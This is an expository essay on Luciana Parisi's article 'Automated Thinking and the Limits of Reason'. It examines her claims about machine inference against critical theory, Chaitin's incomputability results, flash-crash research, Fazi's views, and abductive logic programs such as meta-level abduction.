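# Luciana Parisi's "Automated Thinking and the Limits of Reason" and the idea of machine epistemology

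## What does the article claim, and whom does it argue against?

*Automated Thinking and the Limits of Reason*, an article by the cultural theorist Luciana Parisi, argues that reasoning has been automated and that cultural critics have failed to recognise this. It was published in *Cultural Studies ↔ Critical Methodologies* in October 2016 (volume 16, issue 5, pages 471–481). According to Duke University's *Luciana Parisi* page, she is Professor of Literature there, and her earlier papers deal with biotechnology, digital architecture and sexual difference. The article is part of a long debate within critical theory, which studies how forms of knowledge serve power. Many critical theorists hold that computers carry out instrumental reason, meaning reason reduced to finding efficient means to unquestioned ends, and that what they do is therefore less than thought.

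Parisi begins the abstract with the historical claim that the spread of computation through culture has turned media into algorithmic devices and, more importantly for her, has automated reasoning, "the most precious faculty of the human". She argues against fellow critics who flatly refuse to count algorithmic thinking as thinking. In her view, they miss the arrival of a "dynamic form of automated reasoning", which exposes the limits of their approach to calculation. By dynamic she means that rules can change in the course of a computation, an idea she draws from the mathematics of what no algorithm can compute. She is more guarded about capitalism, treating its tie to automation as important but not as settling what machine reasoning is. She writes that the alliance between automation and the digital infrastructure of neoliberalism is "not without significance", but that critics need to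 look at the specific "posthuman form of cognitive capitalism", an economy that draws profit from knowledge and feeling.

Only this abstract and five keywords are publicly available from the article: automation, deductive method, inferential reasoning, evolutionary computation, and logic of continuity. The detailed reasoning below comes from essays Parisi published before and after it, chiefly *Instrumental Reason, Algorithmic Capitalism, and the Incomputable* (2015) and *Critical Computation* (2019), the second of which she drafted at about the same time as the article.

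Parisi's claim is stronger in some texts than in others. In the article's abstract, she claims that reasoning itself has passed into machines. In a footnote to *Critical Computation*, she writes that algorithmic cognition "is yet to acquire the function of reason", and in another footnote she rejects both the idea that automation is opposed to thinking and the idea that the two are the same. All of these statements are consistent with a fairly modest position, that something in learning machines has the form of inference and that a critic who rules this out by definition will never find out what it is.

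### Deduction, induction, abduction

Much of the argument depends on what counts as inference. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who introduced the term abduction, illustrated the forms of inference with a bag of beans, an example that Harvey Mudd College's *Probabilistic Abduction* (2021) sets out step by step. Someone who knows that every bean in a bag is white can deduce that a handful taken from it is white. The conclusion of a deduction must be true if its premises are. Someone who does not know what the bag holds, draws a handful of white beans and concludes that all the beans in the bag are white has made an induction, an inference from observed cases to a general rule. A single black bean in the bag would refute that rule. Abduction starts from a puzzling fact and proposes a hypothesis that would explain it. Someone who finds white beans near a bag known to hold only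 white beans might infer that they came from the bag, though they may have come from somewhere else.

Parisi applies this scheme to the history of artificial intelligence. *Critical Computation* treats the classical programme, in which a machine manipulates symbols by rules fixed beforehand, as automated deduction, because the premises already contain the results. On her account, the field shifted from the 1980s onward towards systems that learn from data, which is automated induction. The programmer supplies examples, and the algorithm finds a rule that fits them. Parisi calls this the automation of automation, since the machine now produces rules as well as following them. The periodisation is rough (neural networks go back to the 1940s, as she notes elsewhere), but it lets her ask whether computing has also lost inference if deduction no longer dominates it, a question her opponents skip.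 Her answer relies on abduction, which the abstract does not mention and *Critical Computation* treats at length.

### The case against calculation

Martin Heidegger gave the most sweeping version of the view that Parisi opposes. In *Reprogramming Decisionism* (2017), she returns to his 1969 essay "The End of Philosophy and the Task of Thinking", where he argued that cybernetics, the science of control and communication through feedback, completes Western metaphysics. On his account, after the sciences separated from philosophy, cybernetics turned ideas into information to process, replaced the search for truth with a search for effective results, and made language an exchange of news. He thought the task left for thinking lay outside the distinction between rational and irrational, in a kind of truth that nobody can demonstrate.

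Parisi's reply is mostly historical. Heidegger's heirs assume that technoscience can only rework what people have already thought. But between the late 1940s and the 1980s, researchers built models that learned by trial and error, and the field's aim shifted from validating results towards discovering them, so the assumption needs revising. This history weakens the part of Heidegger's case that rests on what machines can do, but it does much less to answer his complaint that cybernetics replaces truth with results. Parisi herself describes a "technological decisionism" in which a quick, clear decision matters more than a correct one, which sounds like an updated version of that complaint.

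Other critics reach a similar verdict on economic grounds. Bernard Stiegler, as Parisi reads him in the 2015 essay, holds that thinking and feeling now drive profit. Capital captures them and reduces them to cognitive and sensory functions, so that desire and knowledge survive only as probabilities in a binary code. Maurizio Lazzarato thinks this overstates the role of knowledge. He argues that finance controls the cycle of value and that the most universal power relation today is between creditor and debtor. In his account, automation keeps debtors in their place through credit reports, assessments and databases. The two disagree about what capital seeks, but both treat automation as a means of capture, and neither has a reason to examine what happens inside it.

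Parisi finds that many of her contemporaries respond to the idea that calculation captures life by looking for a part of life that escapes it. They appeal to affect (bodily feeling before it becomes conscious emotion) and to intuition as what she calls "the safe enclaves of pure uncertainty and singularity". They often draw on Gilles Deleuze, for whom thought moves through sensation and intensity. Thought of this kind looks like the opposite of a Turing machine, the abstract device that works through discrete steps and defines what an algorithm is.

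Parisi answers that capital already exploits the escape from reason that the critic praises. Marketing sells moods and lifestyles, and prediction systems act on people's tendencies before anyone has formed an intention, which the philosopher Brian Massumi calls pre-emption. In *Critical Computation* she concludes that liberation from universal laws and the triumph of nonconscious intelligence have become "paradoxically equivalent", since platform companies offer that escape as a service. This is probably her best argument against the humanists, because a reader can accept it while believing that machines do not think at all.

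### The optimists

Parisi is also critical of those who welcome the machines. She uses the term "digital philosophy" for the view, which she associates with Stephen Wolfram, that computation underlies both the physical world and the mind. Its main model is the cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell changes its state by a fixed rule that depends only on its neighbours. Such simple rules can generate intricate patterns, and digital philosophers infer that nature and thought work in the same way. Parisi objects that this merges being and thought, because a single algorithmic description has to cover both the physical process and the thinking about it. Thinking can then only deduce what the rules already contain, and deduction becomes a theory of reality as well as of thought.

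The article gives less space to the singularity, meaning the full replacement of humans by advanced AI, and to transhumanism, which looks forward to an evolutionary union of human and machine. In *Instrumentality or the Time of Inhuman Thinking*, Parisi points out that both treat machines as means to an end people have already chosen, which is to overcome human biological and cognitive limits. The enthusiasts are oddly close to the Heideggerians here, since both assume that a machine is an instrument, though they disagree about whether to welcome that.

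The article also argues against trust in data, the belief that with enough data, correlations can replace explanations. Parisi cites the legal theorist Antoinette Rouvroy, who describes this statistical regime as "indifferent to the causes of phenomena" and fears that it leaves less room for criticism. Parisi partly shares this worry, and acknowledges that a network trained on data people have already sorted into categories can amplify the racial and gender biases in the data. But unlike Rouvroy, she refuses to let the commercial use of induction define what a learning machine is.

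In these disagreements, Parisi relies on a distinction drawn by the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars between the scientific image of human beings, which describes them through physical and biological processes, and the manifest image, in which they understand themselves as thinking and acting for reasons. One school finds symbol processing in the brain and concludes that thinking is symbol processing, while another draws the same kind of conclusion from fast, embodied, local patterning. Parisi argues that both infer what reasoning is from a description of the mechanism. She holds, with the pragmatists, that rules of reasoning grow out of social practice, so no description of the mechanism can be complete on its own.

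### Hayles and the missing inference

Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who has written on cybernetics for decades, belongs to the second of those schools. *Critical Computation* is a tribute to her. In 2014 she proposed that cognition extends far beyond consciousness. She distinguishes conscious thinking, nonconscious cognition and material processes. Nonconscious cognition interprets information and makes decisions without awareness, and Hayles finds it in humans, other animals and technical devices. In one example, she compares a hammer with a trading algorithm. People designed both for a purpose, but she attributes cognition only to the algorithm, because its goal-directedness is built into the network of data on which it runs and lets it decide quickly.

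Parisi considers Hayles's account of cognition a real advance. The historian of science Lorraine Daston had described algorithmic procedures as mindless sets of instructions, whereas Hayles shows that algorithms form new patterns as they match and select data, faster than human consciousness can follow. If her account is right, cognition does not require awareness.

Hayles's account leaves out inference. The devices she describes succeed because they skip it, solving problems without formal languages and recognising patterns without working through the chain of cause and effect behind them. Parisi notices that commercial prediction works in much the same way. A theory of machine cognition that stops there describes the existing system but gives critics no way to ask how a machine might evaluate an error, revise a rule, or propose an explanation. Hayles could reply that she keeps a separate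 tier for conscious thought and never meant the nonconscious tier to do its job. The dispute is then about whether inference belongs only to conscious thought. Hayles had already separated cognition from consciousness, and Parisi wants to separate inference from it too. That is a bolder step, and it needs a separate argument about what machines infer.

### Capital and the crisis of rules

Parisi sums up the political argument near the end of *Critical Computation*, where she warns that critics of cognitive capital may have mistaken "the crisis of rule-bounded logic" for the end of reasoning as such. The assembly line followed a deductive model in which managers set the rules, machines executed them, and any deviation was a fault. Later capitalism made use of deviation. Parisi describes this change in Marx's vocabulary, which she uses somewhat freely. Under formal subsumption, capital imposes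 unchanging rules on social life; under real subsumption, it works through interactive systems that learn from whatever people do, including their errors. Critics saw the fixed rules disappear and concluded that reason had disappeared too. Some mourned it, and others celebrated affect. But other forms of inference remain when one fails, and critics who give up on reasoning leave the study of automated reasoning to the companies that own it.

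Parisi opens the 2015 essay with high-frequency trading. Physicists at the University of Miami reported in 2013 that financial markets had entered an "all-machine phase" after 2006, in which algorithms trade with one another in under a millisecond. A person needs about a second to notice a danger and react. The physicists found large numbers of extreme price events too brief for any human to take part in, and linked their spread to the collapse of 2008. For Parisi, such a system no longer simply carries out its builders' plans. She concludes that neither capitalism nor its critics can contain the tendency of automated processing to go beyond the rules it began with. She also warns against "naïve enthusiasm", because the same processing remains central to making money.

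The logical half of Parisi's argument is sound. Induction and abduction are inference, and the decline of rule-following programs does not show that machines have stopped inferring or that people should. The political half is weaker. A market that escapes its operators has exceeded somebody's plan, but a flood can do that without reasoning, and the speed of a crash does not make anyone freer. Parisi needs the mathematics of incomputability to justify the step from "capital does not fully control this" to "this is a mode of thought". She needs a further argument to draw political conclusions from that, and the essays of 2015 to 2017 mostly just hint at one.

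### An objection from the Soviet 1960s

Keti Chukhrov (2020) objects to the whole undertaking in *The philosophical disability of reason*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*. Chukhrov groups Parisi with the philosopher Reza Negarestani as thinkers who reclaim philosophy only to confine it "mainly to the body of computation". Chukhrov argues that by treating algorithmic creativity as a philosophical procedure, they lose the doubt, contradiction, and awareness of death and of reason's own incapacity that made philosophy worth reclaiming. On this reading, Parisi's incomputable is merely data that the system has not yet used.

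Chukhrov takes the counter-argument from Evald Ilyenkov, a Soviet Marxist who wrote against the cyberneticians of the 1960s and 1970s. Some of them claimed that self-regulating systems develop and are therefore dialectical, like thought. Ilyenkov answered that blood circulation also regulates itself. Dialectics requires a relation to something outside the self that changes what the self is, and human thought has this relation because it never resided in the brain alone. His favourite case was Alexander Suvorov, who was deaf and blind and earned a doctorate in psychology. When a student asked how his mind could have developed without those senses, Suvorov replied that he saw and heard through the eyes of all his friends, and of all humankind. Ilyenkov concluded that building a machine that thinks would require a whole machine civilisation, independent of the human one. An algorithm that meets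 a contradiction must solve it or neutralise it. In Ilyenkov's satire *The Mystery of the Black Box* (1968), the machines put an end to thinking by inventing a device that swallows every contradiction.

The charge of confinement is not quite fair. Parisi had said in 2015 that the algorithmic mode of thought encompasses human qualities "without representing" philosophical or critical thought, and in 2017 she asked for philosophy and machines to develop in parallel. Chukhrov's gloss on the incomputable also misses the word's mathematical sense, which covers what no algorithm can solve or compute in full, however much data it processes. The argument from Suvorov is harder to answer, because Parisi agrees with its premise that logic grows out of social practice. But in *Critical Computation* the machine receives the social as data about what people have done, while for Ilyenkov a thinker has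 to depend on others, need them and act with them. Parisi never explains why such data should be enough.

### Colonialism and race

Since about 2020 Parisi has taken a different approach to the argument, partly through the Critical Computation Bureau, a collective that e-flux journal describes as intervening in the technological politics of racial capitalism. In *Black Feminist Tools, Critique, and Techno-poethics* (2021), written with Denise Ferreira da Silva, she returns to Heidegger and Stiegler with a new criticism. She argues that both try to rescue technology by reconnecting it to *poiesis*, or creative making, and so keep the idea of Man as creator and technology as his tool. Parisi draws on Louis Chude-Sokei's history of blackness and machines, which shows how nineteenth-century writers compared enslaved Black people to automata. These writers held that the "slave-machine" could perform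 tasks and imitate choices but could not originate a concept unless paired with a human mind. Parisi finds the same judgement in today's complaint that AI does not know what it is saying.

This changes the criticism Parisi made in 2016, when she treated the refusal to call machine reasoning thinking as a limit of critical theory, a mistake about computers. In her later account, the refusal repeats an old judgment about who counts as a thinker. Parisi (2021), in *Interactive Computation and Artificial Epistemologies*, extends this argument to cognitive science. She borrows the Caribbean theorist Sylvia Wynter's sociogenic principle, the idea that a social order becomes embodied until its hierarchies seem natural, and argues that formal and neurological models of cognition serve as origin stories of the human. A month later, Parisi (2022), in *Recursive philosophy and negative machines*, concludes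 that the founding assumptions of both philosophy and automation must change, a position much less favorable to existing computation than that of the 2016 article.

The new charge is persuasive as a diagnosis of critics' motives, though it adds no evidence about machines. Writers were wrong to deny thought to enslaved people, but it does not follow that critics are wrong to deny it to software.

The larger revision concerns indeterminacy. In 2015 Parisi held that capital could not contain the unpredictable part of computation. In *Recursive Colonialism and Cosmo-Computation*, which she wrote with Ezekiel Dixon-Román in 2020, the system makes use of it. Recursion, the feeding of a system's outputs back into its inputs, allows colonial power to absorb each disturbance and carry on. The system even keeps covering over the halting problem, Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell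 in advance whether any given program will stop, by adding another axiom. Dixon-Roman, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive apocalypse*, accordingly treat the worldwide deployment of AI as an intensification of racial capitalism. The earlier essays left it unclear why unpredictability would help against capital, and the later ones in effect concede that it may not help by itself. Dixon-Román and Parisi (2025), in *Cosmocomputation and Negpoethics*, set out to write a politics of noise where others had written an epistemology of it, and they look for resistance among dispossessed people, whose rebellion the system has to keep taming. They still maintain that the noise "cannot be canceled out".

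## Do the limits of computation give machines their own way of thinking?

Parisi's conviction that no system can cancel the noise in computation dates from the 2015 essay, where she derives it from mathematical logic. She argues that logicians found something in computation that no set of instructions contains, and that automated reasoning now works with it. She is answering critics of instrumental reason, who see the computer as returning only what its instructions already contain. In *Alleys of Your Mind*, the 2015 collection that includes the essay, Matteo Pasquinelli sought to recover the constructive role of error and breakdown in intelligent machines, and Parisi treats randomness similarly. She builds on theorems by Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Gregory Chaitin. The theorems are sound, but the implications she draws from Chaitin's are questionable.

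### From Gödel to Turing

In the 1920s David Hilbert hoped to base all of mathematics on a fixed list of axioms with mechanical rules of proof. Gödel ended that hope in 1931. He showed that if a formal system proves only truths, has axioms a machine could list, and is strong enough for basic arithmetic, then there is a statement about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor refute. A stronger system may prove that statement, but there will be others it can neither prove nor refute.

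Parisi takes Gödel's result to mean that no finite set of rules can determine "the state of things before things can run their course". But the result only concerns what a formal system can prove about numbers. Finite rules do settle many other things in advance, such as the fact that neither player can force a win at noughts and crosses.

Turing reached a related limit in 1936. Hilbert had asked for a mechanical method of deciding whether any given proposition is provable. Turing defined what a mechanical method is and proved that none can do this. The modern version of the proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program halts on a given input. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program halts on its own text, then loops forever if it does and stops if it doesn't. Run on its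 own text, D halts exactly if it does not halt, so H cannot exist. Gödel's gap follows from this. If a system that proves only truths could settle every question about halting, a machine could do what H does by searching through the system's proofs one by one until it found the answer.

### Chaitin's number

Chaitin measured information by the length of programs. His definition assumes a universal computer whose programs are strings of bits, none of which is the beginning of a longer program. The algorithmic information in a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million zeros have a low K because a short loop prints them. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. A string is algorithmically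 random if its shortest program is about as long as the string.

Omega comes from feeding this computer coin tosses in place of a written program. It is the probability that the computer eventually halts:

Ω = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that halt,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. A halting program of three bits contributes 1/8, and one of ten bits contributes 1/1,024. Because no program begins another, the total stays below 1.

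Omega is exactly defined, but no program can print its digits one after another. Anyone who had the first n bits could solve the halting problem for every program of up to n bits. They would run all programs side by side, adding 2^(−|p|) each time a program p halted, until the total reached the value given by those n bits. Any program of up to n bits still running at that point would never halt, because its contribution would push the total past Omega. The first n bits therefore contain about n bits of incompressible information.

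Chaitin derived his own form of incompleteness from this. A formal system that proves only truths can determine only finitely many bits of Omega, roughly as many as there are bits of information in its axioms, plus a constant. To determine more, a mathematician has to add new axioms.

### The limit moves inside

On Parisi's reading, Turing treated the incomputable as a limit outside computation, and Chaitin brought it inside. She argues that rules are now always "infected by randomness", which makes randomness a condition of computing rather than a fault in it. Processing adds unknowable parts to the original instructions, and these parts outgrow the program and come to dominate it. She infers an "irreversible revision of algorithmic rules" and of the ends those rules served. By the end of the essay, she describes this as a "new alien mode of thought" that can change its own initial conditions.

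Parisi distinguishes this from the interactive systems that capital already profits from, which take in variation from outside. She wants a dynamic that is internal to calculation.

Parisi makes two easily corrected errors about Omega. She writes that the letter refers to the probability "that this number is infinite", but it refers to the probability of halting, which lies between 0 and 1. She also treats Omega as Chaitin's name for algorithmic randomness in general, though it is one of many numbers with that property. The harder problem is that Chaitin's theorems describe what no program can produce, while Parisi reads them as describing something present in every program, even though a payroll system, for example, neither contains nor uses Omega.

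Some scholars still hold this reading. Webb (2026), in *Thinking Softly with Incomputability*, builds a theory of "alien learning" on it, using Parisi's 2013 term "soft thought" for machine decision-making with no direct human counterpart. Webb concedes that the halting problem has had little influence on the people who develop large language models. Webb also cites the media theorist Alexander Galloway in support, but Galloway's remarks sound closer to an objection than Webb suggests. Galloway defines incomputability more by what computation cannot do than by "a positive set of capacities", and describes a history in which the computable colonises the uncomputable.

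### Does the output exceed the input?

Parisi relies on one claim to extend the argument from Omega to ordinary programs. She reports Chaitin as explaining that in every computational process "the output is always greater than the input". She repeats the point in *Critical Computation*, citing a 1999 article by Cristian Calude and Chaitin. Neither she nor Webb tests it mathematically, but it can be tested with a standard theorem from Chaitin's own field.

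If "greater" means longer, the statement is false. A program that checks whether a thousand-digit number is prime prints yes or no. If it means richer in information, the theorem rules it out, apart from a fixed allowance. For any computable function f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + c,

where c depends only on f and stays the same whatever x is. The proof takes a line. Attach a routine that computes f to the shortest program for x, and the two together print f(x). The constant c covers the length of the added routine.

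For example, a program of a few hundred characters can print the first million decimal digits of pi. The output takes up about 3.3 million bits, roughly a thousand times as many as the program, but it contains almost no more information because the program describes it completely. Extending the output to a billion digits adds only the information needed to specify the new stopping point. The digits look patternless, but they are very far from random in Chaitin's sense.

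The case most favourable to Parisi is a program that approximates Omega. A short program can run all the others side by side and print a running total of the probabilities of those that halt, which approaches Omega forever. In the limit, finite rules do lead to a random number. Parisi may mean this when she calls randomness "partially intelligible" in Omega. But each printed total contains no more information than the number of steps taken to reach it, up to a constant, and there is no general method for determining how many of its digits are correct. The program also repeats the same loop throughout, without revising any of its rules.

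### What survives, and experimental axiomatics

Parisi is right that computation can surprise the people who write the rules. No general method can predict what a program will do, and often the only practical way to find out is to run it. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a Turing machine with only ten instructions that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and it took until 2024 for a group of researchers to prove that no halting machine of that size runs longer. Nobody could have learned this just by reading the instructions. This seriously weakens the critic's view that calculation only delivers results already known. Still, the machine takes the same 47,176,870 steps every time. Its behaviour is hard to predict, but it is completely determined by rules that do not change.

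Machines can also gain information from outside, because the inequality limits how much a program can add to its input but not how much input it can take in. A learning system takes in training data, and usually random numbers for its starting values, so the finished model can hold far more information than the code its programmers wrote. That gives a literal sense to the idea of a machine arriving at rules nobody gave it. But it also poses a problem for the 2015 essay, where Parisi had set aside this outward-facing kind of change as belonging to capital. She moves towards it in *Critical Computation*, where she writes of an algorithmic capacity to "extract more information from data substrates".

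Parisi uses the term experimental axiomatics for rules that a computation reaches by trial. Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari had described an "immanent axiomatics" of capital in which, as she reads them, the performance of behaviours replaces rules. Parisi's version keeps rules, but they come at the end of the process, as "experimental compressions of randomness", and they remain "flexible and yet conclusive". This describes machine learning quite well. A system that finds a rule fitting a million examples has compressed them, and the next batch may force it to change the rule. But it cannot have compressed randomness in Chaitin's sense, because learning depends on the data having some pattern, and random strings are the ones that cannot be compressed.

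Experimental axiomatics is less closely linked to Chaitin than its name suggests. In a passage that Webb quotes, Chaitin proposed that mathematicians should work more "in the spirit of experimental science" and accept some unprovable statements as axioms. This is advice to people about choosing axioms. A program that derives consequences from fixed axioms makes no such choice, so the unpredictability of those consequences does not by itself support experimental axiomatics. Learning supports a weaker version, in which evidence revises the rules but the training procedure and its goal remain as people set them. Parisi's case against instrumental reason requires the goals to change as well, and neither unpredictability nor learning from data establishes that they do.

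### Crashes too fast for people

Parisi takes her trading example from *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), by the Miami physicists Johnson, Zhao and colleagues. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), an earlier preprint by much the same team, gives the figures. The team searched stock prices from 2006 to 2011 for runs of at least ten moves in one direction that shifted the price by more than 0.8 percent in under 1.5 seconds, and found 18,520.

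Price crashes and upward spikes lasting over a second followed a power law, a regular statistical relation between the size of price moves and their frequency. The pattern broke down for shorter events, at around 950 milliseconds for spikes and 650 for crashes. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. The team uses "all-machine phase" to mean this faster range of durations, whereas Parisi presents the phase as a period of history.

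Johnson and colleagues, the physicists Parisi relies on, attribute these crashes to too many trading algorithms following the same simple rules. Their explanation does not involve incomputability. An algorithm that has to act within milliseconds must be simple and can use little past information. In their model, traders who look at the last m price moves have 2^(m+1) strategies to choose from. When m is small, there are more traders than strategies, so many traders use the same one by accident and push the price the same way. Just before a large move, the modelled market becomes "largely deterministic", and Johnson and colleagues suggest averting the crash by adding a few traders with different strategies.

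Later researchers have questioned whether algorithms are needed to cause the crashes. In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) examined 5,529 such events in S&P 500 stocks from 2007 and 2008. In 57 percent of the crashes and 60 percent of the spikes, a single order to trade immediately at the available price moved the quoted price by at least half a percent. A person can place such an order. Braun and colleagues say their analysis "does not corroborate" the earlier account, though their data were timestamped only to the second.

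Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, used finer data for 100 heavily traded stocks in each year and counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The gap between buying and selling prices tended to widen just before an event. They think the most likely cause is a brief shortage of standing orders after human or automated traders cancel them, but they don't rule out other mechanisms. None of these explanations requires a new kind of thought.

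### Fazi and the novelty of following rules

M. Beatrice Fazi, a philosopher of computation at the University of Sussex, also calls machine thought alien to human thought. She attributes its independence to formal axiomatic systems themselves, so her account does not need randomness to loosen their rules. Fazi (2018), in *Can a machine think (anything new)?*, starts from Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a computer counts as intelligent if its answers pass for a person's. She argues that debate has not moved beyond simulation since. Enthusiasts want machines to match the human mind, and critics object that machines only imitate thinking rooted in lived experience, so both judge machines by a human standard. In her view, engineers who make programs evolve and adapt like organisms have not moved beyond simulation either, because they are still trying to make the machine lifelike.

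Fazi prefers to take computation as it is, abstract and step by step, and suggests that following rules can produce novelty. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, it evaluated 200 million positions a second. It won by executing its instructions, a procedure wholly unlike Kasparov's.

Parisi and Fazi even disagree about how Chaitin relates to digital philosophy. Parisi uses his work to argue against it, while Fazi places him beside its advocates and quotes his phrase "all is algorithm". Both views can be right, since someone may believe that the world is an algorithm and also prove that no algorithm computes Omega.

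Fazi's position holds up better against the mathematics. K measures the length of a program regardless of how long it runs, so by this measure the millionth digit of pi is already contained in the program. But anyone who wants to know that digit still has to compute it. A deduction can therefore add to what people know without adding information in Chaitin's sense, and Fazi's kind of novelty requires no more than that. She has a harder time explaining why this sort of rule-following counts as thought. Part of her answer is that nobody fully understands how neural networks reach their results, so nobody can judge their learning by its likeness to human learning. But a process doesn't count as thought just because people don't fully understand it, since the same is true of the weather. Fazi accepts that the terms "machine" and "thought" need continual redefinition, which leaves the question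 open.

In the *Introduction* (2021) to a journal section on algorithmic thought, Fazi describes Parisi's later turn to a different foundation, ludics, which is the logician Jean-Yves Girard's approach to formalism as an interactive logic of rules. On this view, algorithms are acts that can intervene in how a society organises knowledge. Because this argument rests on interaction, it does not require a program's output to exceed its input.

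## In what sense does Parisi say that machines reason by hypothesis?

Parisi thinks reasoning requires abduction as well as induction. A machine makes an induction when it finds a rule in data. Abduction is the step from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. In the longest technical part of *Critical Computation*, she argues that some programs already take this step and that learning algorithms are moving towards it.

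### Peirce's circuit

For Peirce, the three kinds of inference form a cycle. Someone who finds the lawn wet in the morning supposes that it rained (abduction), works out that the road should be wet too (deduction), and goes to look (induction, in Peirce's sense of testing a hypothesis against cases). If the road is dry, they need another hypothesis. Parisi is less strict about the order in the middle of the cycle, but she keeps the two features that matter to her, that inquiry begins with a guess and that mistakes lead to better guesses. She writes that learning requires thinking through "errors, blind spots, unknowns".

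Parisi argues that induction alone cannot produce a new hypothesis because it requires existing concepts. For example, nobody can conclude that all the beans in a bag are white without already having the concepts of bean and white. Following the Italian philosopher Lorenzo Magnani, she allows that induction may produce simple new ideas, but none new enough to form a new hypothesis.

A program that can only count features people have defined for it can't produce new concepts by induction. This is less true of a neural network. In Parisi's 2017 description of image recognition, the network's first layer learns to pick out lines and corners, the second eyes and noses, and the third faces. She says back-propagation, the usual training method, expresses only preselected features. But people normally select only the final labels, and training determines what the layers in between respond to. If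 those intermediate features count as new concepts, induction can produce new concepts after all, and if they don't, learning them is no evidence of abduction.

Parisi also extends to machines the pragmatist view that rules grow out of social practice. She calls this the "use-meaning of data". Data record how people use words, songs or images, and an algorithm working on those records can form hypotheses about what the words, songs or images mean to their users.

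### Magnani's distinctions

Magnani (2016), in *Frontiers of Abduction*, a journal issue on the subject, distinguishes the ways people and programs reach hypotheses. Sentential abduction works with statements in a logical language. Model-based abduction works with diagrams, analogies and thought experiments. Manipulative abduction relies on action, such as handling an object or rearranging a drawing to get information that was not otherwise available. A separate distinction is between selective abduction, which picks a hypothesis from an existing stock, as a doctor does when choosing among known diseases, and creative abduction, which produces one outside that stock.

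Parisi is most drawn to manipulative abduction because it makes doing part of thinking, and she imagines an artificial intelligence that thinks "through automated doing". But most of her examples are logic programs. Magnani credits such formal models with showing how to select good explanations, but says they fail to account for many explanations in science and everyday life.

### Wet grass

Logic programmers define abduction precisely. Given a theory T, an observation O and a set A of permitted hypotheses, an explanation is a set Δ that meets three conditions:

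Δ ⊆ A

T ∪ Δ ⊨ O

T ∪ Δ is consistent

The first condition requires every hypothesis in Δ to come from the permitted set. The second requires the theory and the hypotheses together to entail the observation, and the third requires that they not contradict each other. Programmers usually also prefer explanations that make no unnecessary assumptions.

Suppose T contains the rules that rain wets the grass and that a running sprinkler wets the grass. We observe that the grass is wet, and A contains "it rained" and "the sprinkler ran". Either hypothesis explains the observation. The two together also satisfy the definition, but they assume more than necessary. If we add to T that rain wets the road and that the road is dry, rain contradicts the enlarged theory and only the sprinkler is left. A burst pipe could also have wetted the grass, but the program cannot propose one, because neither T nor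 A includes anything about pipes. This is selective abduction, and the computer scientist Katsumi Inoue, writing in Magnani's issue, says that abduction in AI is generally of this kind.

### Missing rules and unseen causes

Inoue, Doncescu and Nabeshima (2013), in *Completing causal networks by meta-level abduction*, found a way to loosen the restriction. They write each causal rule as a fact, so that a program can hypothesise a rule as easily as it hypothesises rain. The statement connected(g, s) means that s is a direct cause of g, and caused(g, s) means that some chain of causes leads from s to g. Two axioms link them, with the arrow read as "if":

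caused(X, Y) ← connected(X, Y)

caused(X, Y) ← connected(X, Z) ∧ caused(Z, Y)

In the garden, suppose the theory already contains connected(wet grass, sprinkler). Someone notices that the grass gets wet whenever a timer goes off. The observation to explain is caused(wet grass, timer), and the gardener rules out a direct link between the two. The program may assume any other statement of the form connected(…, …). One explanation is connected(sprinkler, timer), the missing rule that the timer starts the sprinkler. Another is that connected(wet grass, X) and connected(X, timer) both hold for some X, a cause that nobody has observed. X may turn out to be something already in the network or something new.

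This is the strongest of Parisi's cases, because nobody has to list the candidate rules beforehand. Inoue and colleagues used the method on a simplified network around p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, and the program inferred that another protein could restore the suppression. It gave only that protein's place in the network. Biologists would still have to identify the protein and run the experiments, so the program covers the first stage of Peirce's circuit and people complete the rest.

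SOLAR, the software that does the computing, is a deduction system. It relies on the fact that a theory plus a hypothesis entails an observation exactly when the theory plus the denial of the observation entails the denial of the hypothesis. To explain wet grass, SOLAR assumes that the grass is not wet and deduces that it did not rain and that the sprinkler did not run. Negating each result gives the two possible explanations. The deduction proves that rain would account for the wet grass, but it does not prove that it rained. Parisi contrasts meta-level abduction with deduction, but a classical rule-following program can evidently produce hypotheses. This conflicts with a history in which AI had to leave deduction behind before it could do anything else.

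Parisi also reads more into the word "meta" than the method supports. She moves from meta-level abduction to "meta-abduction", and then to "the capacity of thinking about thinking". "Meta-level" only means that the program's statements are about rules. Inoue avoids the term meta-abduction in the article for Magnani because it would mean abduction about abduction. Parisi also quotes a remark that the method can start from a goal "that has not been observed yet", and takes it as a sign of speculation beyond the observable. Inoue and colleagues mean something like the desired effect of a drug. A researcher sets the goal and the program searches for links that would bring it about, which is ordinary instrumental reasoning.

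### Two words that Parisi equates

Parisi describes abductive logic as "non-monotonic" and glosses this as "ampliative", but the two terms mean different things. An inference is ampliative if its conclusion goes beyond what the premises guarantee. It is non-monotonic if a new premise can overturn the conclusion without refuting any of the old premises. Deduction is neither, and everyday abduction is usually both. The guess about rain, for example, went beyond the evidence, and the dry road overturned it.

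Inoue and colleagues distinguish going beyond the premises from cancelling earlier conclusions. They call both abduction and induction ampliative, and they run abduction on two sets of causal axioms. The program goes beyond its premises with both sets, but only with the second can adding a link to the network cancel a causal chain that the program has already derived, because a newly discovered inhibitor stops a trigger from working.

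The difference matters because Parisi wants machines both to invent hypotheses and to revise rules. A program that drops the rain hypothesis when given information about the road has revised its conclusion, but it hasn't invented a hypothesis or changed its rules about rain and sprinklers.

### From logic programs to neural networks

According to Parisi, another program, Abductive Concept Learning, learns to classify things from incomplete descriptions. Other systems, such as LINUS, first fill in the missing information and then learn from the completed data. Abductive Concept Learning makes assumptions about missing details while it learns, so those assumptions can affect which rule it arrives at. It can also classify new cases from incomplete descriptions.

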